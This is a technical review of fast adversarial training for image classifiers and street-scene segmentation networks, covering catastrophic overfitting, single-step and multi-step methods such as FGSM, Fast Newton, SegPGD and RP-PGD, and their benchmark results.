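Here η is random noise within the radius. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In their log, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. The same thing happened in a tiny network with only four filters. One of the filters had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

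Mehouachi and Jabari connect the collapse to gradients that are concentrated in a few colour values. For a gradient g over d values, the angle θ between g and the FGSM step satisfies

cos θ = √(P/d), where P = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, and ‖g‖₂ is its Euclidean length. P is roughly the number of values that matter. If all d values have the same magnitude, P = d and the FGSM step points exactly along the gradient. If a quarter of them account for nearly all of the gradient, cos θ is about 0.5 and the angle about 60°, because FGSM still changes the other three quarters of the input by the full ε. P dropped sharply when their network collapsed, but this does not show which caused the other.

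Some images appear to trigger collapse sooner than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided CIFAR-10 by the size of each image's gradient and trained a network on each part. As the step size grew, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies an early sign of collapse, which is that the loss on a few training images falls after an FGSM step meant to raise it.

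### What the network learns instead

All these measurements show that the loss has become strongly curved. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues object that the measurements do not explain why training curves it. Two lines of work suggest that the network has learned an easier way to classify its training images.

He et al. argue that the network learns to recognise the perturbation itself, which they call self-fitting. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. To test whether a collapsed network uses this information, they assigned each image a random label and computed the FGSM step that should make that label less likely. A normal network would choose the random label less than 10% of the time. A network that had collapsed at a radius of 16/255 chose it more than 90% of the time.

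Self-fitting also explains why a collapsed network can do better on attacked images than on clean ones. One of He and colleagues' networks reached 99.3% accuracy on FGSM-attacked images and 75.9% on clean images. Removing one of the 64 channels in its first layer cut accuracy on the attacked images by 86.3 points and hardly changed clean accuracy, so that channel was evidently detecting the perturbation.

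The evidence is weaker at the usual radius of 8/255, where collapsed networks chose the random label at most about 40% of the time. He and colleagues also turned off weight decay, which normally limits the size of the weights, to make the collapse occur reliably. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops a similar idea, comparing the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that switches a network's output.

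Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the shortcut in the images. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, and varied its strength β. At radii of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original images did not collapse. With the patterns added, the result depended on β:

- When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the patterns and training stayed stable.
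- When β was about equal to ε, training collapsed.
- When β was much larger than ε, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification, and training stayed stable.

In the middle case, the pattern predicts the class perfectly on clean images, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust network must also use the picture. Tests with mismatched patterns showed that the network trained with PGD used both. The network trained with FGSM also used both until about epoch 8, then collapsed and relied on the patterns alone.

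This experiment is the best causal evidence available, because changing the data produced a collapse that would not otherwise have occurred. The effect also appeared on four other datasets. The experiment shows that easily erased features can cause a collapse, but they may not cause every one, since ordinary photographs contain no planted patterns. Similarly, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features that several classes share.

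Pan kept a slowly changing running average of the weights and measured loss and accuracy along a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77%. According to Pan, such a small change in loss does almost nothing to push training back to the robust weights.

This conflicts with the shortcut explanations, which imply that collapsing lowers the training loss considerably. The 7.5% may understate the change, however, because Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which sets the target confidence in the true class to about 64% instead of 100%. The loss then cannot fall below about 1.44, while pure guessing gives 2.30, so even a large improvement is a modest percentage. Pan's measurements better explain why a collapse tends to last than why it starts.

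### The repairs and what they cost

Kim and colleagues address the collapse by searching for a suitable step length. Their method computes one FGSM direction, divides the step into c equal parts and runs the network at each dividing point. It then trains on the point nearest the clean image that the network misclassifies, or on the full step if there is none. If the network already misclassifies the clean image, the method leaves that image unaltered, so training begins mostly on clean images and the attack steps lengthen as the network improves.

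Each check needs a forward pass but no gradient. Counting forward and backward passes equally, FGSM training takes four passes per image, and the search with c checks takes c + 4. Three checks should add 75% to the training time, but training took 3.9 hours instead of 3.2, or 22% longer. Checks use less memory than gradient computations and can run in larger batches. For street scenes, the Fast Newton Method of Wiens and Hammer calculates a step length instead of searching for one.

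Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. Reducing this penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times as slow as with FGSM. Kim and colleagues measured 13.6 hours for GradAlign and 11.1 for seven-step PGD training, so GradAlign can take longer than the method it is meant to replace.

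The remaining repairs need no extra passes. ATAS, the method in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, gives images with large gradients shorter steps, using gradients that the attack computes anyway. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step and, as *SORA* (2026) notes, does not clip the result. Mehouachi and Jabari change the shape of the step:

δ = ε · sign(g) · ( |g| / ‖g‖_q )^(q−1)

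With q = 1, this is FGSM. A larger q makes smaller changes to colour values with small gradients. The method raises q for images whose gradients are concentrated.

| Repair | Training time compared with plain or random-start FGSM |
|---|---|
| Random start | About the same |
| N-FGSM | About the same |
| ATAS | No extra passes |
| Adaptive step shape (Mehouachi and Jabari) | 1.02 times |
| Step-length search with three checks (Kim and colleagues) | 1.2 times |
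| GradAlign | 3 to 4 times |

### How close single-step training now comes

Older comparisons are hard to combine because each team trained differently. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than 20 methods with the same network, data and schedule. They tested each method with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results.

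| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 50-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17 | 42.49 | 37.28 | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66 | 48.27 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
| Step-length search | 84.80 | 51.46 | 38.33 | 2,121 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 53.07 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 52.87 | 47.99 | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 55.97 | 49.99 | 2,605 |
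| Multi-step PGD | 85.35 | 46.31 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 54.17 | 50.49 | 7,027 |

The single-step methods also use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the last row. LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, scores within half a point of that row and takes 37% of the training time. N-FGSM is 2.7 points behind but trains as quickly as plain FGSM. Yao and Pan helped develop LIET, though they have published the benchmark's code and results.

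The model trained with Kim and colleagues' search scores 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the gap for most of the other methods is four to six points. This suggests that the model's gradients are partly misleading, which weakens PGD.

The benchmark makes collapses look milder than they are because, for each run, Pan and Yao kept the version of the network with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. That version usually came from before any collapse, so plain FGSM scores 37% rather than zero. Even with this selection, the method from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, which penalises the abnormal images described in that thesis, averaged only 8.74% on the harder dataset Tiny ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.65 over three runs. At least one run must have scored about 2% or less, although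 the thesis reports that the method eliminates the collapse.

Pan's November 2026 method has the best single-step results so far. It penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight points. Training takes about half as long as with multi-step PGD.

| Dataset | Best earlier single-step result under AutoAttack (%) | Pan (%) | Multi-step PGD with weight averaging (%) |
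|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.10 | 50.45 | 50.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.64 | 27.15 | 26.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.88 | 20.47 | 19.77 |

Single-step training has therefore caught up with standard multi-step training on small images at 8/255, but its reliability is less certain. Without the reset, Pan's method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, it collapsed in none of four, but four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

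One of Pan's runs without the reset lost its robustness on the test images while its accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images stayed high. Early stopping or a reset triggered by that accuracy would have missed this loss. A developer using single-step training therefore needs to test the finished network with a stronger and more varied attack. The same precaution matters for segmentation networks trained on half-attacked data, where gradient obfuscation can hide the same weakness.

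## Can single-step training match multi-step training on street scenes?

Only one published study appears to have trained a street-scene network on single-step attacks and compared it with multi-step training. In that study, Wiens and Hammer calculated a suitable step length for each image. Their network did about as well as one trained on three-step attacks and took less time to train. But they tested both networks against attacks of only ten steps, and three-step training is a low standard to match. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that single-step training does not work well for segmentation, but they published no test of this claim.

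### How the Fast Newton Method sets the step length

To prevent catastrophic overfitting, Kim and colleagues try several step lengths and use the shortest one that makes the network misclassify the image. Wiens and Hammer objected to using this approach for segmentation because every trial needs another forward pass, and because an image with a label for every pixel has no single point at which the whole prediction becomes wrong. Their Fast Newton Method instead calculates the step length from one gradient.

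For an image with a single label y, the method starts from the gain, which is the raw score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class:

g(x, y) = z_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of z_i(x)

The gain is positive when the network chooses the true class, negative when it chooses another, and zero at the boundary. To reduce it, the attack moves every colour value by ε against the sign of the gradient:

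x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ g)

If the gain is close to linear around the image, this step reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values:

g(x_adv) ≈ g(x) − ε · ‖∇ₓ g‖₁

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the length that should just reach the boundary:

ε = g(x) / ‖∇ₓ g‖₁

This is one step of Newton's method for finding where a function crosses zero. Steps are longer for images that the network classifies by a wide margin and shorter for images with large gradients. The shorter steps may help with stability, because *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* found that large-gradient images trigger collapse sooner. Doubling all the network's scores would not change the step length, since the gain and its gradient would both double.

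Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had already derived Fast Newton's step length for ℓ∞ attacks in *DeepFool* and noted the link to Newton's method. Their attack repeats the step until the label changes and computes a gradient for every rival class to find the nearest boundary, whereas Fast Newton takes one step towards the class with the second-highest score. Wiens and Hammer do not cite DeepFool, and their contribution is to extend the idea to segmentation.

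In segmentation, each pixel j has its own gain gⱼ and so its own ideal step. Averaging those steps would require a separate gradient for each pixel, or about 507,000 gradients for one of the 712 × 712 crops that Wiens and Hammer trained on. They average the gains first, which takes only one gradient:

ḡ = (1/HW) Σⱼ gⱼ  and  ε = ḡ / ‖∇ₓ ḡ‖₁

### An example with four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels with one grey value each. The gains are 4 for a road pixel, 3 for a car pixel, 2 for a building pixel and −1 for a pedestrian pixel that the network already mislabels. The average gain is 2. If the gradient of the average gain is (+40, −30, +20, −10), the absolute values of its entries add up to 100 and the step length is 2/100 = 0.02. The attack lowers the first and third grey values by 0.02 and raises the other two by the same amount. In the linear approximation, the average gain falls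 by 0.02 × 100 = 2, to zero.

The formula does not determine how that fall is distributed over the pixels. The table gives three possibilities.

| Pixel | Gain before | After an even fall | After a fall mostly on the pedestrian | After a fall on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4 | 2 | 3 | −0.1 |
| Car | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Building | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Pedestrian | −1 | −3 | −6 | 0.3 |
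| Average | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second possibility, the attack causes no new errors. In the third, the network mislabels the road, the car and the building, but now labels the pedestrian correctly.

### Where the derivation is weak

Wiens and Hammer acknowledge that averaging makes the approximation looser. The consequences described here follow from their formula, but they do not discuss them.

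The average gain can be zero even when most pixels keep their correct label. If 90% of a clean image's pixels have a gain of 1 and the other 10% have a gain of −9, the average is already zero, so the step length is zero and the network trains on the clean image as though it had been attacked. If every pixel were wrong, the average would be negative, so a zero average cannot describe a completely fooled image. Fast Newton therefore targets a mask that is only partly wrong, while the min-max formulation of adversarial training calls for the worst perturbation within the radius.

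A negative average gain reverses the step. With gains of 1, 1, 1 and −7, three of the four pixels are correct but the average is −1. If the absolute gradient values again add up to 100, ε is −0.01. Subtracting a negative step raises the average gain, so the attack makes the image easier to label. This probably happens often at the start of training, when the layers that assign the labels are untrained and most pixels are wrong. It should become rare as the network improves.

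DeepFool avoids the reversal by measuring the margin from the class the network currently predicts, so the margin is never negative. Kim and colleagues avoid it by leaving misclassified images unchanged. Wiens and Hammer mention no equivalent safeguard, although setting negative steps to zero would be enough.

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to pixels that are already badly wrong. The gain has the advantage of weighting all pixels equally, because its derivative is +1 for the true class's score and −1 for the best rival's, however confident the network is. Fast Newton therefore changes the direction of the FGSM step as well as its length.

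### The experiment

Wiens and Hammer trained a PSPNet with a pre-trained ResNet50v2 feature extractor on Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. They randomly flipped, resized, rotated and blurred the images, then cropped them to 712 × 712 pixels for Cityscapes and 472 × 472 for PASCAL VOC. Unlabelled areas counted in neither the loss nor the gain. They compared five training methods:

- normal training without attacks
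- FGSM with a fixed step of 0.03
- FGSM with a random step length between 0 and 0.03
- BIM with three steps of 0.01 and a radius of 0.03
- the Fast Newton Method

The four adversarial methods attacked each training image with a probability of 50%. The radius of 0.03 limited only the FGSM and BIM attacks. Fast Newton has no preset radius, so its steps can grow as the network becomes harder to fool. Wiens and Hammer count this as an advantage because there is nothing to tune, but they do not report how long the steps became. Fast Newton may have trained on larger or smaller perturbations than the other methods.

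Unlike the random start that Wong and colleagues introduced, the random-length method begins at the clean image and varies only how far the attack moves. Wiens and Hammer did not test a random start, which was already the standard low-compute fix for image classifiers.

They attacked the trained networks with FGSM and ten-step BIM, at radii from 0 to 0.04. They plotted mIoU against radius but did not print the values.

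### What the curves show

Fixed-step FGSM training overfitted to its own attack. On both datasets, the network's mIoU under FGSM was highest at radii of 0 and 0.03, the two used in training, and dipped between them. An attacker could therefore do more damage by changing the image less, which matches the gap Kim and colleagues found in image classifiers. Under ten-step BIM, the network's mIoU fell very quickly as the radius grew, as did the undefended network's.

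The single-step test ranked the methods misleadingly. On Cityscapes, the two networks trained with FGSM did best under FGSM, followed by the BIM-trained network and then Fast Newton. Under the multi-step attack, the order changed:

| Training method | Cityscapes under ten-step BIM | PASCAL VOC under ten-step BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Falls very quickly | Much worse than the best three |
| FGSM, fixed length | Falls very quickly | Much worse than the best three |
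| FGSM, random length | Clearly better than fixed length | Clearly better than fixed length, below Fast Newton |
| Fast Newton | Better than BIM training at small radii, equal at larger ones | Very similar to BIM training |
| BIM, three steps | About equal to Fast Newton | Very similar to Fast Newton |

Random step lengths helped a great deal, although they did not depend on the image. Wiens and Hammer conclude that varying the step length is what matters, and that a calculated length is better than a random one. The experiment only partly supports the first conclusion, because the random steps were also shorter, averaging 0.015. Training a network with a fixed step of 0.015 would have separated the two effects. The second conclusion has a similar problem, because Fast Newton also replaces cross-entropy with the gain. Combining random step lengths with the gain would have shown how much of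 Fast Newton's lead came from calculating the length.

Wiens and Hammer mention no repeated runs. Small differences between the curves, such as Fast Newton's lead over BIM training at small radii, could therefore be due to chance.

The ten-step attack was also weak at the largest radii. Its steps of 0.004 add up to 0.04, so at that radius a colour value reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. Wiens and Hammer chose the smallest step that could reach 0.04, as a compromise between computing time and attack strength.

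More importantly, matching a three-step network may be weak evidence of robustness. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet on Cityscapes with three attack steps of the same size, and its mIoU was 28.79% under ten-step PGD but 3.95% under 100 steps. Fast Newton could match three-step training in a ten-step test and still have almost no robustness to a longer attack. There appears to be no published retest of Fast Newton that would settle this.

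### Could Fast Newton training still collapse?

Wiens and Hammer expect the method to avoid catastrophic overfitting. They reason that a network that classifies both the clean image and the nearest adversarial image correctly should also classify the images between them correctly. The argument is plausible, but a very similar method has failed on small images.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* describes training a classifier on one-step ℓ∞ DeepFool attacks, which have nearly the same step length as Fast Newton. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, robustness to ten-step PGD began to fall at about epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. Training was stable at 6/255. A random start kept it stable up to 16/255, but the network was less robust than it could have been.

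The collapse was slower than with FGSM, and it came with training attacks that became shorter and stopped being useful. There was no region of errors between the clean image and the attacked one, and longer steps still did more damage than shorter ones. The attacks probably shortened because the step length is the gain divided by the size of the gradient, so much larger gradients produce much shorter steps. The gradients grew suddenly when the classifier collapsed.

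The same could happen to Fast Newton, which has no lower limit on its step length. Wiens and Hammer's curves show no sign of it, but they cover only finished networks and do not give the number of epochs. A developer could record the average step length during training with little extra computation, because the method already calculates that length. A sudden fall would be a warning sign.

### How much time it saved

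The 2022 version of the study adds measured training times, which Wiens and Hammer's 2021 preprint did not include. The table shows the increase in training time over normal training. The last column shows the increase that the k + 1 rule predicts when half the images are attacked.

| Training method | Extra time, Cityscapes (%) | Extra time, PASCAL VOC (%) | Rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, fixed length | 12.5 | 31.8 | 50 |
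| FGSM, random length | 12.3 | 34.7 | 50 |
| Fast Newton | 12.0 | 31.2 | 50 |
| BIM, three steps | 45.9 | 98.2 | 150 |

Fast Newton takes the same training time as FGSM, since the only extra work is adding up gradient values that the attack has already computed. The differences in training time among the three single-step methods are probably measurement noise, because choosing a random number cannot add three percentage points on PASCAL VOC.

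Fast Newton took 23% less total time than three-step training on Cityscapes and 34% less on PASCAL VOC. Both savings are useful but smaller than the 40% that the rule predicts.

Wiens and Hammer do not explain why the increases are so far below the rule, but their figures can be used to estimate how long each attack step takes. Only half the images are attacked, so doubling the extra time and dividing by the number of steps gives the time for one attack step relative to normal training on one image. On PASCAL VOC, this is about 0.65 for both fixed-length FGSM and BIM. An attack step needs about two-thirds of the arithmetic of a normal update, so the PASCAL VOC times are almost exactly as expected from the arithmetic alone.

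On Cityscapes, the same calculation gives only 0.25 to 0.31. If an attack step again needs two-thirds of the arithmetic, then 54–62% of normal training time went on work that the attack does not repeat. This work is most likely image preparation, since a full Cityscapes image has four times as many pixels as the crop the network receives, while PASCAL VOC photographs are much smaller. If so, faster image loading would shorten normal training on Cityscapes, and each attack step would take longer relative to it.

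### The claim that single-step attacks are too weak

Gu and colleagues, by contrast, write that the single-step methods that work for image classifiers do not work well for segmentation, because one step cannot create sufficiently damaging examples. They do not cite Wiens and Hammer, whose preprint had appeared the year before.

They also did not test the claim. Their tables include networks trained with three or seven attack steps, but none trained with one. They use FGSM and their own single-step attack, SegFGSM, only to attack networks that were already trained. Training on SegFGSM would have been the obvious test, since it ignores pixels that the network already misclassifies.

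Their measurements support the premise. An attack used in adversarial training has to fool a network that is already partly robust, so its strength against such a network matters more than against an undefended one. The table shows the mIoU of Gu and colleagues' PSPNet on Cityscapes after three-step training.

| Attack on the three-step-trained network | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 71.28 |
| FGSM | 57.50 |
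| SegFGSM | 56.53 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 28.79 |

FGSM removes 14 points of mIoU and ten-step PGD removes 42. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's image classifier, the gap between the two attacks was only about three points just before the collapse. Training only on single-step attacks would thus expose a segmentation network to much less of the damage that longer attacks can do. However, part of the gap in the table may be specific to this network, because training on clean images half the time could have made its gradients misleading near the clean image.

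Results from two-step training also support Gu and colleagues. Croce and colleagues trained a UPerNet, another segmentation network, on ADE20K with two attack steps, without starting from a robust classifier. They then attacked it with SEA, their ensemble of attacks.

| Radius | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 73.4 | 36.4 |
| 0.25/255 | 58.5 | 20.9 |
| 0.5/255 | 27.5 | 5.1 |
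| 1/255 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

On ADE20K, two-step training gave no robustness even at an eighth of the usual attack radius. Croce and colleagues report that satisfactory robustness required more epochs than normal training and up to five attack steps. Single-step training with the same set-up would probably fail too. But this may not hold for Cityscapes, which has far fewer classes than ADE20K, or for single-step training with a carefully chosen step length.

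Wiens and Hammer's results contradict Gu and colleagues only if matching three-step training is enough to say that single-step training works. The two single-step methods with varied lengths clearly improved on an undefended network under a ten-step attack, so training on single-step examples can provide some robustness. Neither study shows whether it can also make a network withstand a 100-step attack or SEA.

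### "Free" training

The "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues also saves time, by using one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the image and the weights. It updates the perturbation and the network together, m times on each batch. Wong and colleagues explain that each update to the perturbation is a full FGSM step, and that the perturbation carries over to the next batch instead of starting again from zero. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total computation close to that of normal training.

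Free training falls between single-step and multi-step training, because each weight update adds only one attack step but the perturbation builds up over several updates. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 33.9% with two repeats to 46.8% with eight, while clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 86.0%. Ten repeats brought no further gain. Training with eight repeats took about as long as normal training.

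In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) applied free training to the segmentation of medical scans, not street scenes. They used five repeats and a radius of 8/255 to train a network that finds organs and tumours in three-dimensional CT and MRI images. Across ten tasks, free training generally made the network more robust, and in most tasks the network lost little accuracy on clean scans. Large structures such as the liver benefited most.

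The evaluation used four attacks adapted from AutoAttack but was fairly weak. The gradient attacks ran for only five steps in the main experiments and at most 20 in additional ones. One of the four attacks, FAB, failed to find any damaging perturbations, and Daza and colleagues suspect that its design does not suit segmentation. Their results make free training worth trying on street scenes, but five-step attacks give little evidence of how much robustness would remain under longer ones.

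### Work since 2022

Recent research on robust segmentation has mostly moved towards stronger training attacks. For example, Song and colleagues use an attack that needs several steps because it first perturbs the pixels the network is least confident about and then spreads to more confident ones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation and object-detection models, compares published results for only two robust segmentation networks, a PSPNet and the UPerNet that Croce and colleagues trained with several attack steps.

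N-FGSM and LIET, two of the single-step methods that now come close to multi-step training on small images, appear to have no published test on street scenes.

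## What does multi-step training buy, and what does it cost?

On Cityscapes, attacking the training images with seven gradient steps instead of three raised a PSPNet's mIoU under 100-step PGD from 3.95% to 22.8%. The extra steps lowered clean mIoU by 1.4 points and, by the k + 1 rule, required 1.8 times the computation. Training with attacks designed to be more damaging has usually added less robustness than the extra steps did. Outside driving data, the largest saving has come from starting with an already robust backbone (the part of the network that extracts features).

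### Plain PGD training and DDC-AT

In *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) set the pattern for most later Cityscapes studies. They trained on batches that were half clean images and half images attacked by three-step PGD, with no random start, a radius of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01. This plain form of adversarial training made the network more robust but lowered its clean mIoU by 5.6 points.

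Their second method, DDC-AT, aims to win back some of that loss. It relies on the fact that an attack changes the predicted label of some pixels and not of others. Pixels whose label changes probably lie near a decision boundary, and Xu and colleagues argued that one set of output layers has trouble learning the clean and attacked versions of such pixels together. During training, they therefore gave the network three sets of output layers, or branches, on a shared backbone:

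- The main branch learns from all pixels of attacked images, and from clean pixels whose label survives the attack.
- The auxiliary branch learns from clean pixels whose label changes under attack.
- The mask branch learns to predict which clean pixels should go to the auxiliary branch.

Suppose the network labels a kerb pixel as pavement in the clean image and as road in the attacked one. The auxiliary branch then trains on the clean version and the main branch on the attacked version. Once the attack no longer changes the label, the clean version moves to the main branch too. By the end of training, almost all pixels have moved, so the developer can discard the other two branches and the finished network runs at its normal speed.

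DDC-AT training takes more computation than the 50% adversarial share suggests. Finding out whether a clean pixel's label would change requires attacking the image, so the published algorithm attacks the whole batch and then trains on half of the attacked images. By the k + 1 rule, three-step DDC-AT takes about 4 times the computation of normal training, rather than the 2.5 times that attacking half the batch would take. This doesn't count the extra forward passes that sort the pixels.

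The table shows the mIoU that Xu and colleagues reported for PSPNet on Cityscapes.

| Training | Clean (%) | 2-step attack (%) | 4-step attack (%) | 6-step attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.6 | 26.2 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Half the images attacked with PGD | 69.0 | 46.7 | 32.9 | 25.8 |
| DDC-AT | 71.7 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 28.7 |

DDC-AT was better by 2.7 points on clean images and 2.9 points under the six-step attack. Both figures are averages over two training runs, with standard deviations of one point or less. The runs varied more on PASCAL VOC, where Xu and colleagues compared DDC-AT with two other ways of dividing the pixels. The results under the six-step attack were 33.8%, 31.8% and 30.4%, and they differed by no more than the standard deviations, which reached 4.0 points. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer one division over another.

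Six steps were also too few to measure how robust these networks were. Xu and colleagues wrote that increasing the attack from six steps to ten or 20 changed mIoU on PASCAL VOC by at most 2.5 points. But when Gu and colleagues attacked the released DDC-AT PSPNet for that dataset, its mIoU was 28.46% after ten steps, 19.03% after 20 and 10.51% after 100.

### More steps or a better attack?

Gu and colleagues kept the half-and-half batches but replaced PGD with SegPGD, their attack that focuses at first on correctly classified pixels and needs no extra gradients. They trained with either three or seven attack steps, using a step size of 0.01 and a radius of 0.03. These are their PSPNet results on Cityscapes, with mIoU in percent.

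| Training attack | Clean | 10-step PGD | 20-step PGD | 40-step PGD | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.98 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DDC-AT, 3 steps | 71.86 | 24.40 | 20.90 | 17.93 | 12.97 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.30 | 9.29 | 3.95 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.01 | 33.52 | 25.23 | 19.22 | 13.04 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.85 | 26.00 | 24.75 | 23.86 | 22.80 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.21 | 27.13 | 25.56 | 24.29 | 23.13 |

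With three training steps, switching from PGD to SegPGD raised mIoU under the 100-step attack by 9.1 points. Keeping PGD but increasing from three steps to seven raised it by 18.9 points. At seven steps, switching to SegPGD added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance because Gu and colleagues averaged just two runs.

The same pattern holds for DeepLabv3 and for PASCAL VOC, though less strongly. *RP-PGD* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the DeepLabv3 figures beside those for PSPNet. The next table shows the gains in mIoU under 100-step PGD, averaging the gain from more steps over the two attacks and the gain from SegPGD over the two step counts.

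| Network and dataset | Gain from 7 steps instead of 3 (points) | Gain from SegPGD instead of PGD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| DeepLabv3, PASCAL VOC | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Training PSPNet with seven steps of PGD instead of three protected it much better against a 100-step attack, but a ten-step test would have hidden this benefit. Under ten-step PGD, the three-step network scored 28.79% and the seven-step network 26.00%. The seven-step network also scored 8.4 points lower under DeepFool and 7.4 points lower under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient attack. But increasing the attack from ten to 100 steps lowered the three-step network's score by 24.8 points, to about 4%, and the seven-step network's by only 3.2 points, to about 23%. A developer who tested with only ten steps would have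 chosen three-step training, which takes less compute.

Seven-step training may do better than three-step training partly because its attack can move further. Gu and colleagues' published algorithm starts from a random point within the radius. A colour value that starts with a shift of −0.02 can reach only +0.01 in three steps of 0.01, although the limit is +0.03. About half the values can reach the limit in the attack's favoured direction in three steps. Seven steps are enough from any starting point, so seven-step training can use larger perturbations as well as more accurate gradients. Training with three longer steps would separate the two effects, but Gu and colleagues did not try it.

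Even seven-step SegPGD training left PSPNet with only a third of its clean mIoU under the 100-step attack.

### RP-PGD

Zhang and colleagues argue that SegPGD treats all mislabelled pixels alike when it should not. In a 100-step attack on a PSPNet, less than 1% of the pixels that were wrong in the clean image ever became correct, so the attack gains little by working on them. Pixels that the attack itself has pushed into error return to the correct label more easily. RP-PGD therefore sorts pixels into three regions at each step i of an N-step attack and weights their cross-entropy separately:

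| Region | Pixels | Weight | Weights in a three-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Correct in the clean image and at every step so far | (2N − i)/2N | 0.83, 0.67, 0.50 |
| Boundary | Correct in the clean image but wrong at some later step | (i − 1)/2N | 0, 0.17, 0.33 |
| False | Wrong in the clean image | 1/2N | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 |

A pixel in the boundary region stays there even if its label becomes correct again.

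The attack's second component targets the features inside the network. For each class, it averages the feature vectors of the pixels in the true region to get a prototype. It then changes the image to make the prototypes of different classes more alike, so that the last layers are less able to distinguish a car from a road. The region loss makes up 75% of the total and the prototype loss 25%.

Most of the attack's strength comes from the region loss. On an adversarially trained PSPNet for PASCAL VOC, 100 steps with the region loss alone left 9.83% mIoU, while the prototype loss alone left 26.17%. Using both losses left 7.69%.

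Zhang and colleagues then trained on half clean and half attacked images, as Xu and colleagues had done. On Cityscapes, three-step RP-PGD training gave PSPNet an mIoU of 71.58% on clean images and 18.57% under 100-step PGD. Seven-step training lowered the clean mIoU to 70.08% and raised the mIoU under attack to 26.04%. These are the best results in their comparison, but their figures for PGD and SegPGD training match Gu and colleagues' to the last digit, so they probably copied them instead of retraining those networks. Differences in set-up could account for some of RP-PGD's lead. They also report an mIoU of 5.32% for DDC-AT under 100-step PGD, well below Gu and colleagues' 12.97%.

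Three-step RP-PGD training would save almost half the computation of seven-step SegPGD training, and Zhang and colleagues describe its results as comparable or even superior. That holds under ten-step PGD. Under 100-step PGD, the three-step networks scored 0.3 to 4.6 points lower in all four combinations of network and dataset, so the better training attack again made up for only some of the missing steps.

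### EroSeg-AT

In January 2026, Song and colleagues proposed an attack that begins with the pixels the network is least sure of. They argue that a segmentation network uses surrounding pixels to correct local errors, so an attack should first take the weak pixels and then spread to the stable ones around them. Their attack, EroSeg, starts with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, then raises the threshold according to

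τₜ = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

The threshold is 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three, so only the most confident pixels are still exempt at the end of a three-step attack. TsallisPGD uses the opposite order, starting with confident pixels. The threshold formula selects pixels by confidence alone, regardless of their position in the image, although the method is described as spreading.

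EroSeg also gives foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and pixels of class 0 a weight of 0.3. In PASCAL VOC, class 0 is background. Cityscapes has no background class, and its usual training labels use 0 for road. If Song and colleagues applied the rule unchanged, the attack gave road pixels less weight than pixels of any other class.

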